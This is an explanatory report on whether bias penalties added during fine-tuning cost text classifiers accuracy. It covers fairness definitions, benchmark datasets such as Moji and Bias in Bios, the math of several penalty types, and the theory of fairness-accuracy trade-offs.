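# Do bias-reduction penalties cost accuracy in fine-tuned text classifiers, and how is the cost measured?

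## Text classifiers, group bias and the penalty added during fine-tuning

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and recruiting tools use them to infer a person's occupation from an online profile. Classifiers often make more mistakes about some social groups than about others. One remedy is to add a term, called a bias penalty or regulariser, to the number that training minimises. The penalty grows when the model treats groups differently or relies on words that name a group. Researchers disagree about whether it worsens the classifier's performance, partly because they measure performance differently.

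### From language model to classifier

Most classifiers in this debate begin as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The standard example is BERT, from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, showed that such a model needs only one additional output layer to take on a new task. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and after the network's last layer the marker's position holds a list of 768 numbers, h, which serves as a summary of the whole text. In the set-up that Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, describe, the new layer multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per category, then turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

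p(c | h) = softmax(Wh)

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. W starts out as random numbers and the first predictions are useless. Training improves them by means of examples with known labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

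An example whose correct label gets probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. Training changes the model's weights in small steps, one batch of examples at a time, in the direction that lowers the sum.

A network of this size can partly memorise its examples, so researchers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training split, choose settings on the validation split, and report results on the test split, which ideally they use only once. Sun and colleagues, for instance, went through their training data at most four times and kept the version that did best on the validation set. Validation and test examples are together called held-out data.

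Sun and colleagues used full fine-tuning, adjusting every weight in BERT along with W. Freezing the pretrained part, the encoder, and training only what sits on top of it takes less compute. With 28 categories, W has 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights, against roughly 110 million in BERT. Much of the evidence on bias penalties comes from frozen encoders. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, trained two small layers on top of fixed encoders and left fine-tuning to future work. With a frozen encoder, a penalty can only change how the top layers use h. Under full fine-tuning it can change h itself, which might let the model reduce bias with less loss of accuracy, or might let it learn new shortcuts. The accuracy loss measured on frozen encoders therefore may not hold for fine-tuned ones. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may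 vary*, fine-tuned fourteen models with 12 million to 400 million weights, but they reduced bias by adjusting the outputs afterwards, not by adding a penalty.

Fine-tuned classifiers can still match or beat prompted chatbots on some tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared BERT and two related models with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tasks, and found that the fine-tuned models did as well or better, and were faster and cheaper to run. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most of them on genre and topic. Stronger chatbots have come out since, so the comparison may have changed. Regardless, a bias penalty is added to the training loss, so someone who only writes prompts cannot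 use one.

### What group bias looks like

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, on short sentences with undisputed labels. These included 126 neutral statements such as "We are a group of Muslims", with seven groups substituted in turn. The first model classified 20.6% of these statements correctly and marked the other 100 as hate speech. The second classified 58.7% correctly.

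A group's name could be enough to make the first model flag a sentence, yet the model correctly passed 99% of harmless sentences with swearing in them and 87.7% of insults aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. Ordinary testing barely revealed this sensitivity to group names. The two models were 38 points apart on the neutral statements but had nearly the same macro-F1 on held-out tweets, 70.8 and 70.3. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of items needing a flag that got one. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes.

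The same thing happens with real prose. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a fine-tuned BERT labels a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate speech. The sentence contains the word "black" twice.

Commercial services have had the problem too. An early version of Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words like "gay". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later version still did this, but less. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services in 2024. The audit included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, from a partly machine-written dataset. Google's text moderation service labelled 385 of the 400 toxic.

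### Three definitions of equal treatment

Reducing bias during training, or reporting it, requires a numerical measure. Three definitions are common, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a toxicity classifier classifies 100 comments that mention a religion and 100 that do not.

| | Mentions a religion | No religion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 40 | 20 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 32 | 16 |
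| Harmless comments | 60 | 80 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 18 | 8 |
| All comments flagged | 50 | 24 |

Demographic parity requires the model to predict the positive label, here "toxic", at the same rate for each group, regardless of the true labels. The model's rates are 50% and 24%, a gap of 26 points.

Equal opportunity applies only to examples that truly have the label, and requires the model to recognise them equally often in each group. The share it recognises is the true positive rate. If the model recognises 32 of 40 such examples in one group and 16 of 20 in the other, both rates are 80% and the gap is zero.

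Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, here 18 of 60 (30%) for one group and 8 of 80 (10%) for the other. Baldini and colleagues report the larger of the differences in the two rates, which here is 20 points. Other researchers average the two differences, which here gives 10 points.

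This classifier satisfies equal opportunity even though it flags harmless comments about religion three times as often as other harmless comments. Ignoring false positives is a serious flaw in a measure of bias for toxicity classifiers, because the usual complaint about these systems is that they silence people. Equal opportunity is better suited to tasks like matching people to occupations, where the harm is failing to recognise a qualified person. Under demographic parity, even a classifier that made no mistakes on these 200 comments would show a 20-point gap, because it would flag 40 in one group and 20 in the other. Its gaps on the other two definitions would be zero.

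When a classifier has more than two categories, there is one gap per category, and researchers have to combine the gaps into a single number. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) surveys how they do this and finds little consistency. Suppose the true positive rate gaps between women and men are 2, 2 and 20 points for three occupations. The mean is 8, but the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight, is about 11.7. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of bias for the same predictions.

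### The datasets, and whose group it is

A handful of datasets supply most of the evidence. They differ in what "group" refers to.

Moji groups tweets by the writer's ethnicity, using African American or Standard American English as an indirect sign of it. The task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones. In the version that Shen and colleagues used, the training set of 100,000 tweets is deliberately skewed: 40% are happy and in African American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The test set has equal numbers of all four combinations.

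*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) concerns the person a text describes. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies and removed the opening sentence of each, which names the person's occupation. The model uses the rest of the text to predict which of 28 occupations the person has. The researchers took gender from the pronouns. Many people write their own biographies in the third person, but the researchers could not be sure who had written any given one. The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers, and many have uneven numbers of women and men. The researchers therefore set aside 10% of the biographies for validation and as much as 25% for testing, to have enough women and men in every occupation.

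In toxicity classification, the group is usually the one a comment mentions. Jigsaw, also known as Civil Comments, contains about two million comments from online discussions of news articles, with toxicity ratings and tags for mentions of religion, race, gender and sexual orientation. Only about 8% of its test comments are toxic, so a model that never flags anything scores roughly 92% accuracy. HateXplain contains about 19,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, labeled as hateful, offensive or normal and tagged with the groups they target. The writers' demographics are unknown in both datasets, so a gap between groups means that the model handles a subject differently, which may or may not affect members of the group most. The groups also overlap. Baldini and colleagues point out that 40% of the Jigsaw test comments that mention men also mention women, so they compared comments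 that mention a topic with comments that do not.

For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a model reads the facts and predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court found the state had violated. The groups are based on the applicant's age or gender, or on the state the applicant is suing.

### The penalty and its cost

Penalties differ in what they count as bias. Kennedy and colleagues penalise the influence of group names on the prediction, and Shen and colleagues penalise differences in loss between groups. The general form is the same:

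total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

Here λ, the penalty strength, is a number that the developer picks before training, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A has a cross-entropy of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.10, and model B has 0.42 and 0.02. At λ = 0.1, the totals (cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty) are 0.410 for A and 0.422 for B, so A has the lower total. At λ = 1 they are 0.50 and 0.44, so B does. The totals are equal at λ = 0.25, where B's extra 0.02 of cross-entropy is exactly offset by 0.25 times its 0.08 reduction in the penalty.

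If training always reached the lowest possible total loss, a positive λ could never push cross-entropy on the *training* data below its level at λ = 0, because ordinary fine-tuning minimises only cross-entropy. The same isn't true of held-out data, since a model that fits its training examples slightly less well may do better on new ones. This is why the dispute is about held-out performance.

The accuracy cost is then a difference between two models:

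accuracy cost = held-out performance at λ = 0 − held-out performance at the chosen λ

The model at λ = 0 is the baseline. It should have the same architecture, data and training procedure as the penalised model, so that only λ differs. The cost is positive when the penalised model is worse than the baseline and negative when it is better. For measures where lower is better, such as validation loss, the signs are reversed. The cost should be reported with the measure and dataset used, because it means little without them.

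Shen and colleagues' 2022 results, averaged over ten runs with frozen encoders, show how much those two choices matter. On Moji, their class-by-class penalty raised micro-F1, which counts every example equally, from 72.09 to 75.03, a cost of −2.94 points. It also reduced the gap in true positive rates from 40.2 to 10.8. On Bias in Bios, micro-F1 fell from 82.19 to 81.52, a cost of 0.67 points, while macro-F1 for the same models fell from 75.95 to 72.07, a cost of 3.88. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, so some of the difference may not be due to λ.

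Researchers hold three competing views on the loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues express a common one when they call the trade-off between performance and fairness inherent, meaning that a model must give up some accuracy to treat groups alike. Others attribute the loss to biased labels and skewed test data, on which a fairer model scores lower because it doesn't reproduce their bias. Some, supported by results like those of Kennedy and colleagues, hold that a moderate penalty reduces accuracy little or not at all and can even improve the classifier.

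## How the main bias penalties work

*FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for reducing bias in language models, defines a regulariser in the form given above, as a task loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalties differ in the quantity that λ multiplies. Researchers use a substitute for the group gap that changes smoothly, because training lowers the loss in small steps and a gap in true positive rates usually stays exactly the same after a small step. The gap changes only when an example crosses the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, moving a score from 0.70 to 0.69 does not change the gap. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* that such a substitute can diverge from the measure people care about. Their own substitute is a smooth version of the difference in accuracy between two groups.

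### Gaps in loss

Shen and colleagues compare the groups' cross-entropy. For every batch they compute the average loss for each combination of label and group, and the average for each label as a whole, and then add up the differences:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_y Σ_a |L(y,a) − L(y)|

L(y,a) is the average cross-entropy over examples from group a with label y, and L(y) is the average over all examples with label y. Every example needs a group label during training, but not when the finished classifier is used.

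The penalty uses the difference in loss as a substitute for the gap in true positive rates. For happy tweets, cross-entropy is the average of −log p(happy), which Shen and colleagues treat as an approximation to minus the log of the true positive rate. The approximation is loose. Suppose the model gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 for every happy tweet in one group and 0.6 for every one in the other. It classifies all of them correctly, so the gap in true positive rates is zero. But the losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so the penalty still pushes them together.

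A second version of the penalty replaces L(y) with the average loss over the whole batch. This also evens out the loss between categories, which helps when some categories are much harder or rarer than others.

### Why a loss-gap penalty reweights the data

Adding this penalty amounts to changing how much each group counts in training. Take a single label and two groups, A and B, and suppose the model serves B worse, so that L_B is larger than L_A. The average for the label lies somewhere between the two. Its distances from L_A and L_B therefore add up to L_B − L_A, whatever the sizes of the groups. If A and B make up shares m_A and m_B of the batch, the part of the total loss that concerns this label is:

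m_A L_A + m_B L_B + λ(L_B − L_A) = (m_A − λ) L_A + (m_B + λ) L_B

The worse-served group's weight rises by λ and the better-served group's falls by λ. Shen and colleagues prove this for two labels and two groups, but the example that follows is not from their paper. It uses 0.4 and 0.1, the shares of happy tweets in African American English and in Standard American English in the Moji training set.

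| λ | Weight of A (better served) | Weight of B (worse served) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0.15 the two groups count equally, as they would in a balanced dataset. Above 0.4, A's weight is negative, so the total loss falls when A's loss rises. Suppose L_A is 0.3, L_B is 0.6, and the model cannot lower L_B. At λ = 0.15 the total is 0.225, and raising L_A to 0.6 would increase it to 0.30, so training would not raise L_A. At λ = 0.5 the total is 0.33, and raising L_A to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.30. Training would then make the classifier worse for A without making it better for B.

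But once A's loss passes B's, the signs swap and the penalty pushes A's loss back down. The two weights always add up to 0.5, so lowering both losses by the same amount always lowers the training objective. A large λ forces the losses to be equal without driving A's loss up indefinitely.

Negative weights occur in practice. Shen and colleagues chose a λ of 0.5 for Moji, above the 0.4 share, and micro-F1 on the balanced test set still rose, so a negative weight need not harm held-out performance.

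On Bias in Bios, the chosen λ is 0.01, and the penalty applies it to every occupation regardless of size. That value is small compared with professors' share of the biographies, about 0.30, but larger than rappers' share, about 0.0035. As a result, whichever gender the model does better on among rappers has a negative weight.

Rare occupations also make the penalty noisy. A batch of 2,048 biographies, the size Shen and colleagues used, contains about seven rappers. Averages over so few people will nearly always differ between women and men, even if the model has no real gap. Because the penalty takes absolute values, these chance differences don't cancel out across batches.

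Shen and colleagues also tried the two halves of the penalty separately, tuning λ again for each. These are the results on Bias in Bios, averaged over ten runs:

| Version | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75.95 | 82.19 | 16.68 |
| Full penalty | 72.07 | 81.52 | 12.80 |
| Only raising the worse-served group's weight | 72.09 | 79.95 | 8.98 |
| Only lowering the better-served group's weight | 53.17 | 76.66 | 19.22 |

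Lowering the better-served group's weight without raising the other group's cut macro-F1 by almost 23 points compared with no penalty, and it widened the gap. Shen and colleagues suspect that taking weight away from well-served examples especially harms small classes, and the arithmetic supports this. Under the full penalty, the two weights for an occupation still add up to its share of the data. Without the compensating increase, they add up to that share minus λ. For an occupation whose share is smaller than λ, the sum is negative, so the total loss falls when the model gets the occupation wrong for both women and men. Macro-F1 counts every occupation equally, so this damage lowers it much more than it lowers micro-F1.

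On Moji, which has two categories of equal size, neither half of the penalty caused such harm. Micro-F1 was slightly higher with either half alone than with the full penalty, but the gap was about 14 points, compared with 10.8 with the full penalty.

Other versions of the penalty have the same effect on weights. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalises the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups of patients. The penalty raises the predicted probability of the correct answer for patients in the worst-served group, lowers it for those in the best-served group, and has no direct effect on the groups in between.

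### Matching the scores of different groups

A different approach is to compare the classifier's scores directly, without asking how large the loss is. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, did this for a Google product in which a classifier decides whether content breaks a policy. Only a small number of users had shared their demographics. The researchers could use group labels for a fraction of the training data, and they had none when the classifier was running. They used this objective:

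total loss = task loss + λ |correlation between score and group|

They computed the correlation only over content that did not break the policy, because they wanted to equalise false positive rates. They call this equality of opportunity because a positive prediction is the bad outcome in their setting. This differs from the definition in this report, where equal opportunity concerns true positives.

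In their product, the penalty reduced the false positive rate for one group from 1.44 times the rate for everyone else to 1.05 times. But a low correlation between score and group does not guarantee equal error rates. With two groups, a correlation of zero means only that the average scores are equal. Suppose every harmless comment about group A scores 0.3, while half the harmless comments about group B score 0 and half score 0.6. Both averages are 0.3, so the correlation is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of the harmless comments about A and half of those about B.

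Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, addressed this by comparing the whole distribution of scores. Their framework, also from Google, is called MinDiff. It relies on a measure of how similar two scores u and v are, known as a kernel:

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / l²)

The kernel is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The length l sets how fast it falls, and Prost and colleagues used 0.1. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which combines three averages of the kernel over pairs of examples:

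MMD = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

If the two distributions are the same, pairs from different groups are as similar as pairs from the same group, and the MMD is zero. In the example above, the average similarity is 1 within A, about 0.5 within B, and almost 0 between the groups. The MMD is therefore about 1.5, although the correlation is zero.

The choice of penalty can greatly change how much accuracy a classifier loses. Prost and colleagues tested both penalties on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. As they increased λ, the correlation penalty cut the gap in false positive rates between women and men from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. The MMD penalty cut the gap to below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%, compared with 84.5% without a penalty. These were small networks trained on tables of numbers,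 so the figures may not carry over to text.

Accuracy also depends on the kernel length, l. It fell sharply when Prost and colleagues made l much smaller than 0.1, probably because the penalty then reacted to every minor difference between the distributions.

A developer can use the same penalty for any of the three definitions of equal treatment by choosing which examples to compare. Matching the groups' scores over all examples targets demographic parity. Matching them only over examples that truly have the label targets equal true positive rates, and matching them separately for each true label targets equalised odds. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes these versions and handles more than two groups by matching each group's scores to the overall distribution.

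Matching predictions between groups over all examples is the riskiest choice for accuracy. When the label is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so the penalty pushes it toward wrong predictions. Matching predictions only among examples with the same true label doesn't have this problem.

In December 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, proposed another way to compare distributions. For score distributions p and q, their divergence is:

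D = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

It is zero when p and q are identical. They estimate it from the same three kernel averages as MMD, but take logarithms first:

D = log(average within A) + log(average within B) − 2 log(average between A and B)

The logarithms make a big difference when the groups are far apart. In the example with scores of 0.3 against 0 and 0.6, using the same kernel, the divergence is about 17, while MMD is 1.5 and can't go above 2. If the scores move slightly closer together, the divergence changes a lot but MMD barely changes, so MMD gives training only a small gradient. A given λ can therefore be mild with one penalty and drastic with another, and comparing two penalties at the same λ is close to meaningless.

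Liu and colleagues tested their penalty on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, but not on text. They report smaller gaps between groups than with earlier penalties, at competitive accuracy.

### Hiding the group from the classifier

Adversarial penalties act on the representation h, the list of numbers that summarises the text. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from h. The encoder, which produces h, learns to make that prediction fail. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, write the objective as:

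min over encoder and classifier, max over adversary: task loss − λ × adversary's loss

Both losses are cross-entropies. The adversary's loss has a minus sign because the encoder is trained to make the adversary's predictions worse. If the two groups are equally common, an adversary with no information about group membership can get an average loss no lower than about 0.69, by giving each group a probability of 0.5. Training succeeds when even a good adversary can't get below that loss. Developers discard the adversary after training, so it adds no computation when the classifier runs.

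Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe how to train both networks at once by placing a gradient reversal layer between h and the adversary. The layer passes h unchanged to the adversary, which makes its prediction. Training then works backwards through the network, computing the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. The adversary's weights are updated to improve its prediction. The reversal layer then multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it back to the encoder, so the encoder's weights change in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

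Developers still use the method. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, at five strengths from 0 to 1. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to hiring scores computed from biographies, with an adversary that predicts gender.

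Removing information about gender can make the classifier less accurate. If most nurses in the data are women, a representation that makes nurses easy to recognise also contains information about gender, and the encoder can't remove all of it without losing some information about nursing. An adversary that is given only h therefore pushes the model towards demographic parity, even if the developer wants equal opportunity.

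The remedy is to give the adversary the true label. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), the adversary receives the model's prediction when the goal is demographic parity, and also the true label when the goal is equalised odds. Han and colleagues give their adversary h and the true label, with a separate set of weights for each category. The encoder then only has to hide gender among people with the same occupation, so it can still use the fact that nurses are mostly women. On both Moji and Bias in Bios, this gave higher accuracy than the standard adversary at the same level of fairness.

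Representations can still contain the information a penalty is meant to remove, even when the adversary fails to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small recurrent network on tweets to predict sentiment while hiding whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. They then trained a fresh network, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the finished representations. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The figure was 64.5% without the penalty, so the penalty had removed some of the information but far from all of it. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. On another task using tweets from the same collection, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 81.5%.

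Training can also fail. When Elazar and Goldberg set λ above 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never exceeded 50%. Beutel and colleagues turned to the correlation penalty because adversaries were hard to train reliably. In their product, though, an adversary had reduced the ratio of false positive rates just as well, to 1.04.

The method normally needs a group label for every training example. Han and colleagues had labels for both gender and economic status for only 28% of the biographies in Bias in Bios. They trained the classifier on all the data and the adversary on the labelled part, and got a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

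### Swapping one group's name for another's

For toxicity classifiers, the complaint is often about particular words. In the experiments of Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, a model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their penalty, counterfactual logit pairing, ties the two scores together. For each training comment x that contains an identity term, they make a copy x′ with a different term swapped in at random, and penalise the difference in score:

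total loss = Σ cross-entropy + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the logit, the log of the odds that the comment is toxic. The probabilities of 98% and 2% correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8 to the second sum. The model trained with λ = 5 gave both sentences a 14% chance of being toxic.

The method needs only a list of identity terms, with no information about who wrote a comment or whom it concerns, but it works less well on terms outside the list. Garg and colleagues used 35 terms in training and held out others. On short harmless comments, swapping one training term for another changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.140 without the penalty and 0.002 with λ = 5. For the held-out terms, the average change fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

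The method also assumes that the swap shouldn't matter, which is sometimes false. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes the insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their λ = 5 model missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. They judged 27 of the 83 to have an asymmetric counterfactual. Yet the overall area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method they tried. Comments with identity terms are a small part of the data, so a classifier can get noticeably worse on them without much effect on the overall AUC.

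Applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, didn't help, because the model still more or less stopped telling the identity terms apart in all comments. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the penalty made these lists very similar for all the identity terms. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.87 with λ = 5. It was still 0.81 when the penalty covered only harmless comments.

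These were convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than BERT. A fine-tuned BERT represents words differently depending on the context, so it may be better able to treat a term differently in an insult than elsewhere. But *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) provides some evidence of a similar problem. It used no penalty, but trained models on copies of comments with the terms swapped. These models treated groups more equally in harmless texts but less equally in toxic ones.

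### Limiting the influence of single words

Kennedy and colleagues also start from a list of group names, 25 for one of their datasets, but they penalise each name's contribution to the hate speech score. To measure the contribution of a word w, they replace it with a blank and see how much the score s changes. A word's effect depends on the words around it, so they repeat this with different neighbouring words, which a language model supplies, and take the average:

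φ(w) = average of [s(text) − s(text with w blanked out)]

total loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the group names that occur in the text. If blanking out "Muslim" lowers the score by 1.2 on average, the word adds 1.2 squared, or 1.44, to the sum.

Averaging over different neighbouring words isolates what a group name contributes by itself. The penalty reduces that contribution to near zero, but the model can still learn that the name signals hate speech when it appears with, say, a call for violence. Deleting group names from the data removes both kinds of information, and Kennedy and colleagues found that the classifier then missed more hate speech. With the penalty, words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important to the model's predictions, while "muslim" dropped by 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance.

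The penalty works only for words on the list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested it on English tweets about women and measured bias on made-up sentences containing various words for "woman". The AUC among sentences containing a given word, averaged over the words, was 71.0 for ordinary BERT, 78.1 with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, and 68.6 with the penalty when the list was missing identity terms.

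Their own penalty doesn't use a list. In each of BERT's twelve layers, the model builds a new representation of every word as a weighted average over all the words in the text. The weights are called attention. If a word puts nearly all its attention on itself, its representation contains little about the context, and Attanasio and colleagues argue that classifiers overreact to words like this. They measure how widely word i spreads its attention by the entropy:

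H(i) = −Σ_j a(i,j) log a(i,j)

Here a(i,j) is the attention that word i pays to word j. BERT computes several sets of weights in parallel, so the researchers first average them and apply softmax to the result. In a text of four words, a word that attends equally to all four has an entropy of 1.39. One that puts 97% of its attention on itself and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 1.28, because the extra softmax evens out the weights. The penalty is minus the average entropy in each layer, added up over the layers:

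total loss = cross-entropy − λ Σ_layers (average H)

This penalty requires neither group labels nor a list, and *FairLangProc* includes it. It does require fine-tuning the encoder, because the attention weights in a frozen BERT never change, which makes the penalty a constant. The penalty applies to slurs as much as to group names, although a slur on its own is often good evidence of hate speech. Attention is also only an indirect measure of how much a word affects the prediction, so a model could spread its attention widely and still depend on one word.

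### Describing the groups instead of labelling them

Lists of words are of little help with biographies, where gender shows up in many indirect ways. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024), in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, represent each group by a short sentence, one introducing a biography of a man and the other a biography of a woman. Their method is called DAFair. It takes the encoder's representations of the two sentences, X_A and X_B, and measures how similar the representation X of a training text is to each, using the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). Softmax turns the two similarities into a pair of probabilities d, and the penalty measures how far these are from 50/50:

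total loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ KL(d, uniform)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the similarities are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27% and the divergence is 0.11. If the similarities are equal, the divergence is zero. The sum runs over four sentence pairs, which the method draws at random at each step from ten pairs written by ChatGPT.

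The penalty for a pair is zero when X·X_A = X·X_B, or equivalently when X·(X_A − X_B) = 0. This means the text's representation has no component in the direction that separates the two sentences. Ten pairs give at most ten such directions, and BERT's representation has 768 dimensions. Information about gender can remain in the other dimensions, so both the benefit and the cost should be moderate. Iskander and colleagues found roughly this when they fine-tuned BERT on Bias in Bios. The gap in true positive rates fell from 14.7 to 12.3 points, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.3%.

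The method needs no group labels for individual texts, but the developer has to decide in advance which groups matter and how to describe them. Iskander and colleagues acknowledge that a few descriptive sentences may not capture a group's diversity. If some labelled examples are available, developers can replace those sentences with the average representation of each group's texts.

Another penalty that needs no group labels comes from *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026). This penalty pushes apart the representations of words with opposite meanings related to warmth and competence, two common dimensions of stereotypes.

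### The penalties compared

| Penalty | What it equalises or limits | What it needs | How it could hurt the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | Average loss of groups with the same true label | A group label for every training example | A large λ can raise the better-served group's loss, especially in rare categories |
| Score matching (correlation, MMD, Cauchy-Schwarz) | Average score or whole distribution of scores, over all examples or within a true label | Group labels for part of the training data | Matching over all examples forces errors if the label is more common in one group |
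| Adversarial | What a second network can tell about the group from the representation | Group labels, at least for the adversary's examples | Removes useful information that is correlated with the group; training can fail |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | Scores of texts that differ only in an identity term | A list of identity terms | Misses abuse that depends on which group the text names |
| Word importance | The contribution of group names by themselves | A list of group names and a language model | Weakens a cue that is sometimes informative |
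| Attention entropy | How narrowly each word's attention is focused | Only the ordinary training data | Weakens the effect of single telling words, such as slurs |
| Prototype sentences (DAFair) | Similarity of a text to descriptions of each group | Descriptions of the groups | Removes task information that lies in the same directions |

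## The view that reducing bias must cost accuracy

If a developer rules out every classifier whose group gap exceeds some limit, the best remaining classifier can match but never beat the best overall on a given distribution of texts. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, define the cost of fairness as the lowest possible error under the limit minus the lowest possible error without it. A tighter limit only removes more candidates, so in their words "demanding more fairness can never improve performance". When the gap is a difference between two rates, they also prove that the cost curve is convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap raises the lowest possible error by at least as much as the one before.

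This would be true of any restriction, whether or not it involved fairness. It shows only that the cost can't be negative. The cost depends on the data and on the definition of equal treatment, and it can be zero.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Let η(x, a) be the probability that a text x from group a truly has the positive label. Similar texts can have different labels, so this probability is often neither 0 nor 1, and even the best classifier makes some mistakes. Without a fairness constraint, the Bayes-optimal classifier labels a text positive when η(x, a) is at least 1/2.

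With a limit, the best classifier uses the same probabilities but moves the threshold. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the formulas for two groups, numbered 0 and 1, when the classifier knows which group a text belongs to:

demographic parity: flag if η(x, a) ≥ 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ / (2π_a)

equal opportunity: flag if η(x, a) ≥ 1 / (2 − (2a − 1)λ / π_1a)

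The factor (2a − 1) is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so the two thresholds move in opposite directions. π_a is the share of all texts that come from group a, and π_1a is the share that come from group a and truly have the positive label. λ is the weight on the gap, as in a bias penalty, but here it multiplies the gap itself, and the other term is the error rate instead of cross-entropy. If group 1 starts with the higher rate, λ is positive and just large enough to bring the gap down to the limit.

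The formulas come from considering one text at a time. Leaving a text unflagged is a mistake with probability η, and flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − η, so flagging avoids 2η − 1 mistakes on average. Flagging a text from group 1 also widens the gap, and by more when the group is small, so it adds a penalty of λ/π_a. Flagging is worthwhile if 2η − 1 is at least λ/π_a, which rearranges to the first formula. Under equal opportunity, a flagged text affects the true positive rate only if it truly has the label, which happens with probability η. The penalty is then λη/π_1a, which leads to the second formula.

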